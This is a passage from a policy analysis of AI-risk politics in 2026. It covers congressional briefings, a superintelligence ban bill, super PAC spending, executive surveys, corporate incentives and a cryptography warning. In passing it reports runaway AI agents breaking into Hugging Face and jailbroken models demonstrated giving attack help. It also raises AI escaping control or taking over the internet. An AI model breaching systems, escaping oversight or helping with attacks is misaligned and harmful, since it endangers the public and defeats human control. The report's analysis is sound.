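There is also some evidence that expert briefings influence policymakers. In a study of Brazilian towns published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than other towns in the study. In an American state legislature, Adam Zelizer found that briefings on particular bills made members more willing to cosponsor them.

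These results make it plausible that ControlAI's meetings and messages have some effect, but they don't transfer easily to its campaign. A reminder letter costs a mayor almost nothing and brings the town money, whereas supporting a ban on superintelligence would put a legislator in conflict with some of the richest companies in the world. One phone call can also be persuasive partly because phone calls are rare. The first 160,000 messages sent through ControlAI's tools in Britain and the United States came from about 30,000 people, an average of more than five each, and an office may discount messages it recognises as part of an organised campaign.

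A bigger difference is that Bergan's callers and Butler and Nickerson's poll addressed proposals that legislators were about to vote on, while most AI bills never get a vote. A thousand phone calls to ordinary members might win their support and still not get a bill past a party leader or committee chair, and nobody has tested what persuades those leaders and chairs.

### Congress before the midterms

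Congress has held briefings on AI for years without passing much. In the summer of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised briefings for all senators, one of them classified. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023), Schumer said that writing comprehensive legislation would take months, not years. The next year a bipartisan Senate group published a 31-page roadmap that mentioned jobs and national security as well as doomsday scenarios, but no comprehensive law followed. AI had the majority leader's attention and senators had ample expert advice, so a lack of information can't have been the only obstacle.

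By April 2026, House members had grown more worried about AI. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes a roundtable where members of a House Oversight subcommittee questioned AI executives, academics and policy specialists. The roundtable took place shortly after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model could break into computer systems. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether any panelist felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, hoped AI would cure diseases, but he did not trust Congress to set sensible limits and imagined "the house is on fire" in ten years.

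The members had different interests and concerns, though, and it would be hard to write one bill that addressed them all. One was concerned about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about military AI that might refuse to use lethal force on moral grounds. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy consumption. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

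The experts disagreed as well. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members "I don't think it's going to kill us", but still wanted the government to pay for serious research on AI safety. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security. A member who left undecided about extinction could have found a reason to act in either answer.

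Seeing AI's dangers demonstrated seems to have affected some members of Congress more than hearing about them. That month, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the demonstration covered ways to use such tools to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and asked for guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, thought Congress was "light years behind". Both belong to a party whose president opposes mandatory rules. But the demonstration was about people misusing AI, and they might not support a bill about AI escaping human control.

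Congress came under pressure in September. Employees had resigned, the heads of rival companies were asking for restraint, and its own members wanted to know about the runaway agents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in at Hugging Face and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) has a photograph of Sanders speaking on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. The next day he hosted a briefing for senators with AI experts.

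On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) sets out what it would do:

- ban superintelligence permanently
- pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
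- require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. On the same day, heads of technology companies urged the United Nations to act, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

The bill's definition could be hard to apply. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already exceeds most people at mathematics, so a court would need to know which abilities count and which humans to compare the system with. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it by letting a system try.

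The bill had very little chance in a Republican Congress that couldn't agree on much milder rules. The best known of these milder proposals is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Anthropic has also been pressing for a federal law. The one Amodei proposed in November is somewhere between these bills. It would require testing and limit how fast AI may improve itself, but it includes no permanent ban.

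Fortune reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates outside Congress also rushed to publish AI plans that month. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced one, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. AI was still near the bottom of voters' lists of priorities, so the candidates can't have been responding to current public concern. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1961 that politicians watch for "latent" opinion, meaning what voters would care about if something went wrong or an opponent raised it. Governors who expect AI to matter in the 2028 election therefore have good reason to prepare a plan two years ahead.

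### Campaign money

The AI industry began preparing for the 2026 midterms more than a year ahead. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, launched a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes towards elections.

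Leading the Future was modeled on a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 helping friendly candidates from both parties and attacking hostile ones. Such a group needs to defeat only a few people, because if one prominent critic loses, other legislators may decide the subject isn't worth the trouble.

The test case was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote an AI regulation bill and then ran for Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries in 2026, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June, but Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him telling Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Since the networks were on opposite sides, we can't tell from one race how much the spending mattered or whether it frightened anyone else.

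Leading the Future then became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and reported $34 million in hand. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular their industry had become. Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost, including the candidate in Leading the Future's biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

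Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, because Republicans lost almost everywhere in November, whether or not they had money from AI companies. Super PACs also tend to have more influence in primaries, where turnout is low and voters can't simply vote by party. Members of Congress who saw what Bores went through could still reasonably worry about 2028.

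### The White House, innovation and China

President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and can veto any that Congress passes. His position makes it politically risky for Republicans in Congress to support regulation, even if a demonstration frightens them. It has also let companies look responsible without a law, by signing an unenforceable agreement at the White House in September.

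Some people oppose strict AI rules because they worry about the rules' effects, rather than because of donors or the president. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president's veto is useful. In Londono's view, many new members want heavy-handed regulation, but needing the president's signature may push them towards lighter rules that address the main concerns and leave companies room to innovate. People who hold this view can accept that AI is risky and still think a badly written law would delay useful medicines or protect large companies from smaller competitors.

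Legislators hear about China from both sides, more often than they hear any other argument. The case against regulation is that American law can't bind Chinese laboratories, so Chinese companies may catch up if American ones slow down. Trump used this argument against the September warnings. ControlAI replies that only a global ban would work, so its policy depends on an agreement with China. Beall's testimony shows that the rivalry can also be an argument for regulation, if the danger is that an adversary steals or exploits American models. The companies' April briefings to congressional staff covered a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

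### Since the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The next day, Hashim (2026) calculated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, and Hashim doesn't think it decided many votes outside local contests. The election may still have changed AI policy a great deal, even if voters were mostly thinking about prices.

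Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the fall partly to investors' fear that the new Congress would slow AI down and partly to doubts that the industry's enormous spending would pay off.

The same report lists what Democrats plan to do from January. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and also wants a law making clear that companies can be liable when their AI causes harm. Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate again, said one of his priorities is to protect consumers from higher electricity bills. Schumer is thus prioritizing the AI problem that voters had just complained about, while measures against catastrophic risk so far depend on members with less power over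 the agenda.

In October, Democrats on several House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI acting in ways its designers didn't intend. As the minority, they couldn't require answers. They will control the committees from January, whatever Trump does, and can then compel executives to testify. Casar wants that testimony to be under oath. Hearings don't change the law, but they can reveal facts that companies would prefer to keep quiet, and they give members a reason to learn the subject.

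Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. It would make testing mandatory, require government approval of the most powerful models and interfere less with state laws. Overcoming a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so 56 Democrats would need only four Republicans. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

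| | Democratic seats, on Hashim's count | Needed to pass a bill | Needed to override a veto | Republicans needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 56 | 60, with a filibuster | 67 | 11 |
| House | 261 | 218 | 290 | 29 |

A strong AI law therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans willing to defy him. Hashim thinks Trump might sign one, because he hates losing and may fire the advisers who misjudged the election. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. This is possible, but it was a guess made the morning after a landslide. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, says Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which Trump would find awkward to veto, or a crisis could win over enough Republicans.

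In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban. Bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress, so he plans to reintroduce his in 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*. Congress also has a new bipartisan caucus on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes the technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, perhaps including independent testing and incident reports. Such requirements are far less than Sanders wants but close to what the public supports in polls.

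### Europe and China

The European Union regulated AI without waiting for voters to make it a priority. The European Commission, whose members are not directly elected, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The draft was based on Europe's tradition of product safety law and barely covered general-purpose models. When ChatGPT made these models famous, legislators already had a bill in progress and could add rules for them. The Act became law in 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026. European politicians also respond to industry. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying some rules for high-risk uses after companies complained about the burden.

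China's leaders don't face competitive elections. Since 2023, they have required companies to register many public chatbots with the government, largely to control what the chatbots tell people. But Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also spoke of AI that would "always remain under human control" at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing evidently takes some of the dangers seriously, but it may not accept an American company's account of them.

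## What leads business leaders outside the AI industry to engage?

Most companies don't develop advanced AI, but they buy it, lend to or own shares in the companies that build it, or insure businesses that use it. They could make AI safer without waiting for a law, because a supplier can hardly ignore a condition that all its large customers set. Executives have become more worried about AI over the past few years, though most of that worry is about their own businesses.

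### What executives mean by AI risk

Business leaders who call AI a major risk have little reason to care how AI companies build their most powerful models unless they fear what AI will do to society, such as putting millions of people out of work or escaping human control. The head of a supermarket chain might tell a pollster that AI is the biggest risk to her industry because she fears that a rival will use it to set better prices, or that her own chatbot will leak customers' addresses. The first fear is a reason to adopt AI faster, and the second is a reason to adopt it carefully.

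The most quoted survey of business leaders did cover AI's effects on society, but it dates from June 2023. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 42% of chief executives polled at an online Yale University event said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The news site OODA Loop gives the sample as 119 chief executives, so 42% is about 50 people. They had accepted an invitation to the Yale summit, and they answered about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, when the idea was widely covered in the news. They were also asked about what AI *could* do. The result was striking at the time, but it doesn't show what executives think now.

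Newer surveys mostly ask about risks to the respondent's own company or industry. In February 2026, 60% of 142 chief executives named AI or "new technology" as a top risk to their industry, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). AI ranked first for the first time since the Conference Board, a business research group, began asking about it in 2024. Inc. Arabia's *60 percent of CEOs fear AI more than war* explains that executives worried they would invest too little in AI and fall behind, or invest too much and waste the money.

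Their spending plans fit that explanation. CIO Dive reports that the share who planned to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35% in the same quarter. Not all of that money was for AI, but people don't normally spend more when they mainly fear that a technology is dangerous. In another survey, by the business services firm Vistra, half of US executives ranked AI implementation as a top risk, ahead of an economic slowdown. A Vistra executive quoted in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Anxiety Deemed Top Business Risk in 2026* attributed this to fear of falling behind.

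When surveys ask specifically about AI's dangers, executives usually name cybersecurity first. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) includes a survey of 130 executives, mostly from listed American companies. Asked which AI risks mattered most to their company, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy and 27% legal liability. BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,286 executives, also ranks privacy and cybersecurity first, at 53%, followed by "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" at 41%. That second answer could refer to the loss of control that AI researchers warn about, or to a more ordinary problem, such as a bank being unable to explain why its software refused someone a loan.

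The September warnings may have made executives somewhat more worried. The Conference Board surveyed 131 heads of Fortune 500 companies between 21 September and 5 October, shortly after the heads of AI companies had called for restraint. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reports that concern about AI and cybersecurity had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% of the executives named cyberattacks among their top AI-related concerns. The break-in at Hugging Face was an attack on a company, so executives could easily imagine it happening to their own. But the survey doesn't show what caused the increase, and most of the companies kept their investment plans.

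The best evidence on executives' fears for society comes from Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on how they treat workers, customers and communities. In January 2026 it surveyed 103 corporate leaders, 100 investors and 1,000 members of the public on several kinds of AI risk. *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the leaders were highly concerned about "safety and security", described in the questionnaire as preventing accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences. Only 32% were as concerned about the United States losing the AI race, so competition isn't executives' only worry. But all three groups considered misinformation and malicious use the most threatening safety risks, and loss of control had dropped noticeably in the ranking since autumn 2025.

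Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the share of corporate leaders expecting large-scale job losses within two to three years had risen from 13% to 22% by April. The samples had just over 100 people each, so the rise, which the nonprofit describes as a 70% jump, amounts to about ten more people and could be due to chance. Of the leaders, 98% still expected AI to be good for their own company, and 90% expected it to be good for society. Only 17% thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment on helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, compared with 43% of investors and 58% of the public.

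### What companies tell their shareholders

American listed companies must describe their important risks in an annual report called a Form 10-K. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that mention AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and 83% by the end of 2025 (The Conference Board). This count uses a broad definition of AI that includes robots and ordinary automation. A separate review by the Autonomy Institute found that 380 of 503 companies added to their AI warnings or made them more detailed in 2025 (Stanford Law School, *Material by Design*). Large European companies are also disclosing more, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026).

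Most of these warnings are about harm to the company. Carrier Management (2025) reports that damage to reputation was the most common AI risk in the American filings, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Reputational damage would include an AI project that fails in public or a chatbot that insults customers. That focus on the company is expected, because the reports are for investors, who want to know what could reduce the value of their shares.

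The filings are also weak evidence that anyone at the company is alarmed. American law gives companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. Adding a paragraph about AI takes very little effort and might help in court. Once a few companies have added one, cautious lawyers will probably recommend that their competitors do the same.

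Boards have changed much less than the reports have. In The Conference Board's survey, 23% of executives considered their board highly fluent in AI. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7% between 2021 and 2025, while the share with cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, examined 3,048 American companies in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) and found that only 245 disclosed that their boards oversee AI. Even if all 245 were in the S&P 500, at least a third of the companies in the index would have told investors that AI is a risk without disclosing that their boards oversee it.

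*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), by the consulting firm Protiviti, reports that companies whose boards discuss AI regularly get higher returns on it. Discussion may improve decisions, or boards may like to talk about projects that are going well. Either way, the finding gives directors a reason to discuss how to profit from AI, but those discussions may never cover its dangers to people outside the company.

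### Why a worried company may still do too little

A company can take a danger seriously and still spend too little on preventing it, because most of the harm would fall on other people. For example, a hypothetical logistics company lets AI agents run its warehouses and deliveries. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents fail in a way that spreads to other companies' systems, leaves shops and hospitals without supplies, and does $100 billion of damage. The company could prevent this with a $10 million backup system, but it would bear only 1% of the loss.

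| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the agents fail | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss per year, at 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of the backup system | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result of buying it | $90 million gained | $9 million lost |

Society should want the backup system, but a company that cares only about its own money will decline it unless it has to bear more than 10% of the loss. Courts can't always make it bear that much. If the company is worth $1 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, whatever a judge decides. In 1986 the legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem and showed that it makes people take too little care.

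Competition makes the problem worse. A company that buys the backup system when its rivals don't has to raise its prices or accept lower profits. Suppose there are 100 such companies, all equally likely to cause a failure, and they share the damage from any failure equally. Each company's expected loss is then $100 million a year. If all 100 bought the system, each would pay $10 million and avoid that loss. They would all gain from a rule requiring the system, even though none of them gains by buying it first. An executive who refuses to act voluntarily but asks the government for regulation is therefore not necessarily a hypocrite.

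Executives also have personal reasons to focus on the near future. In a survey of 401 financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. A backup system against a rare disaster would be easy to cut. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before it happens, and may get a bonus for keeping costs low. According to *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), half of chief executives think their job depends on getting AI right in 2026, which also gives them a reason to hurry.

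Large investors have somewhat better incentives. A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every listed company is harmed when one of them damages the others. In the example, the fund would lose money on the shops, the hospitals' suppliers and the other logistics companies, so it should want the backup system. But fund managers compete on low fees, and checking the safety practices of thousands of companies is expensive. Each fund also benefits fully from checks its rivals pay for.

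### How a danger to society becomes a business problem

Several kinds of outside pressure can make a company bear more of the harm it causes, or lose business until it takes precautions. Each has worked somewhere, though mostly on harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

#### Liability

In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the discount after travelling. The airline then refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The sum was small, but the decision showed other companies that they could be held liable for what their chatbots tell customers.

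The airline case was easy because it involved one customer, a screenshot of the conversation and a solvent airline. If an AI agent spread through thousands of companies' networks, the victims would have to work out whose agent it was and whose carelessness let it spread. For the very largest losses, liability also runs into Shavell's problem, and the threat of having to pay damages after human extinction can't deter anyone.

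#### Insurance

An insurer can look for dangers before anyone is harmed, and can refuse to pay a customer that hasn't taken the precautions it promised. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. The case gave other companies good reason to check what they had told their own insurers.

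Insurers could set similar conditions for AI agents, such as human approval for large payments. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Insurers can afford one very expensive accident, but they are much more afraid of a fault in a popular model that causes thousands of claims on the same day.

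An insurance exclusion makes the customer bear more of the risk, which gives it a reason to be careful. But exclusions can also lead the government to cover the risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects struggled to get loans. In November 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses, and insurers resumed selling the cover. A government that did the same for AI would bear much of the catastrophic risk, and companies might take less care unless the law also required precautions.

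#### Investor votes

In February 2024 the American union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a report on how the company uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows. The proposal failed with about 37% of the vote, which is high for a shareholder proposal. The average in 2026 was 24%. Even a majority wouldn't have forced Apple to act, because most shareholder proposals are advisory.

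Shareholder votes on AI are still rare. The Conference Board's *Proxy season review 2026* (2026) counts 24 AI proposals among about 3,000 listed companies in the first half of 2026, up from 18 the year before. Proposals on energy use, water and data governance won more support than those asking for broad oversight of AI. This preference makes sense because investors can put a price on energy use, but it means they are least interested in the broad proposals, which might cover catastrophic risk.

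Shareholders have more power when they elect directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board by persuading the largest index funds that Exxon was unprepared for a shift away from oil. Its argument was about Exxon's future profits as much as the climate. A similar campaign over AI would probably need to show that reckless use of AI was losing the company money.

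#### Procurement

A large buyer can create a market for safety. In the mid-1980s, when hardly any American cars had airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for its own staff. Ford built them and soon offered airbags to other customers. Because one manufacturer wanted the contract, the government didn't have to persuade the whole car industry.

Companies that buy AI could require their suppliers to pass independent tests in the same way, and could start from existing standards. In the Society for Corporate Governance's *AI governance from principles to practices* (2026), 70% of companies say they align their AI governance with a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 53% with the EU's AI Act. The NIST framework is voluntary, which suggests that companies will follow a clear standard even when the law doesn't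 require it, but "aligning" with a framework could mean very little in practice.

Procurement is also limited because a buyer can test the model it is buying, but not unreleased ones like those behind the Hugging Face breach. A customer could address this by making its contract depend on how the supplier handles *all* its models, but only a very large customer could expect the supplier to agree.

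#### Disclosure duties

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, fined the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. These were the agency's first "AI washing" cases, and they gave other companies a reason to be careful about what they claimed. But the cases concerned exaggerated claims about AI, not hidden dangers. The SEC has no disclosure rules specifically for AI, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from a law firm that represents shareholders.

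Even perfect disclosure under the present rules could leave out harm to people other than investors, because a company has to report only what might matter to its investors. The logistics company in the example would have to consider a possible loss of $1 billion, but it would have to consider the other $99 billion only if some of the victims could sue or a regulator might step in.

#### Customer trust

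In August 2023, customers of the video-call company Zoom noticed that its terms of service seemed to let it train AI on their calls. Many were angry, and they got Zoom to change the terms within days, faster than a court or regulator could have. The new terms said Zoom wouldn't use customers' audio, video or chats to train AI.

Companies have little public trust to lose over AI. In 2026, 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among people under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. A company that could prove it was more careful than its competitors might win some of these people over. But shoppers are unlikely to know which AI model runs a supermarket's warehouses, let alone how safely its developer trained it, whereas Zoom's customers were protecting their own conversations and could read the offending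 words themselves.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Most warnings about advanced AI don't give business leaders anything obvious to do, but a joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 December did. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps bank transfers and passwords secret by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a company can't remove them by fixing a programming mistake.

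NIST had already published a replacement in 2024, its first post-quantum standards, to protect data from future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the new findings don't affect them. The statement asked everyone to follow the US government's advice and move to these standards quickly. The two AI companies brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, and promised to finish moving their most important systems sooner.

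The statement was also fairly calm, describing the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that disaster wasn't imminent. In terms of research on fear and efficacy, the statement combined a moderate threat with a remedy that many companies can apply. A company can list the places where it uses the old cryptography, ask its suppliers when they will change, and set a date. The change makes its own data safer, so it has a selfish reason to do the work. It still depends partly on others, because a connection between a bank and a payment company is only as modern as the older of the two systems.

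The companies withheld their methods, so most readers had to take the findings on trust. But the National Security Agency had called for an immediate move three days earlier, and the joint statement confirmed that the agency had been referring to these discoveries. This gave business leaders who suspected the AI companies of hype another reason to take the warning seriously.

It is too early to say whether the warning worked. The clearest sign of engagement so far is Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight companies supported the government's advice on 2 December. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. All eight are technology companies, and several sell computing services to businesses that will need to make the transition. No bank, hospital group or retailer signed. The 2027 budgets of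 those kinds of companies will show whether the warning reached beyond the industry.

### Would this carry over to catastrophic risk?

Executives who rank cyberattacks as their top concern may reduce one kind of catastrophic AI risk even if they don't believe in it. Each company that secures its own network to protect itself makes it slightly harder for a swarm of AI agents to take over the internet, a scenario Dario Amodei feared in September.

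But better security at a supermarket doesn't change how an AI company trains a superintelligence. Most of what worries safety specialists happens inside a few companies. Outside businesses can influence those companies mainly by attaching conditions to funding and contracts, or by supporting regulation.

Business leaders seem open to regulation in principle. In Just Capital's January survey, 78% of corporate leaders and 79% of investors thought AI needed more oversight than social media had received, compared with 59% of the public. But social media got very little oversight in the United States, so respondents could hold this view and still want only light regulation of AI. The Conference Board also found that just 9% of executives thought their companies were very prepared to comply with AI regulations, which may make them less willing to support more.

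Business coalitions have changed AI policy when their members' own money was at stake. In 2024 music companies and artists' groups campaigned for a Tennessee law against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices, and the state legislature passed it unanimously. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. Four months later the European Commission proposed delaying some of the rules, though others had also pressed for a delay. Companies outside the AI industry seem to have had no comparable success on catastrophic risk.

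Industry has helped solve a global problem before. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, but the companies that made and used them resisted regulation for years. In September 1986, an alliance of several hundred American producers and users came out in favour of international limits. A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out. The companies expected American rules anyway and preferred limits that also applied to foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, could also hope to make money from substitutes.

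Companies that use AI have weaker reasons to do the same. They can't be sure that strict American rules are coming, and nobody sells a safer substitute that does the same work as the most advanced models. Insurers perhaps come closest to having a reason, since they would face the thousands of simultaneous claims. If they began pressing for safety rules instead of permission to exclude AI from their policies, other businesses would have to take notice, because many can't get a loan or sign a contract without insurance.

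## Is it better to act now or to wait for more evidence?

A legislator can accept that AI risk is serious and still prefer to wait. Suppose a senator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe, but expects to know much more in two years, when Congress could write a better law. The senator is concerned but feels no urgency. Waiting may be right, depending on what could go wrong in those two years, whether a warning would come first, and how much harm a hasty law would do.

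### Reasons to act early

Some mistakes are permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall such a model after releasing it, and its safeguards are easier to remove than a closed model's. If a government learns a year later that the model helps people make a dangerous virus, it can ban further downloads but can't retrieve the copies people already have. Losing control of AI would be the extreme case, because people might have no way to regain control.

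*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a legal argument for regulating AI on the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" of the law professor Cass Sunstein. The principle would justify guarding against the worst case even without conclusive evidence, though governments should choose the cheapest methods that work. Sunstein otherwise criticizes precaution, arguing that a strict rule against taking risks would forbid everything, including doing nothing.

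Institutions also need a long time to respond. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The EU took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law. At the doubling rate METR estimated in January, AI's time horizon would grow about 330-fold in three years. A legislature that starts only once the danger is obvious may therefore finish much too late.

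Finally, delay gives more people a financial reason to oppose rules. Karpf notes that before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The people who bought those shares now stand to lose from a strict law, as do businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI.

### Reasons to wait

People who act early may not know what they are trying to prevent. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also calls the letter premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant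 harm.

That claim dates from June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt in that incident either, but a lack of injuries doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary, just as a driver who gets home safely without a seat belt hasn't shown that seat belts are useless. Governments could also have spent those six months hiring experts and writing rules, work that didn't depend on having more advanced models to study.

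Early rules can easily miss their target. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This threshold was reasonable when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. By 2025, developers were also getting large improvements by letting models do more computing while answering, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the threshold doesn't count that computing.

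Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI led to a treatment that saved a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any that AI caused.

### Collingridge's dilemma

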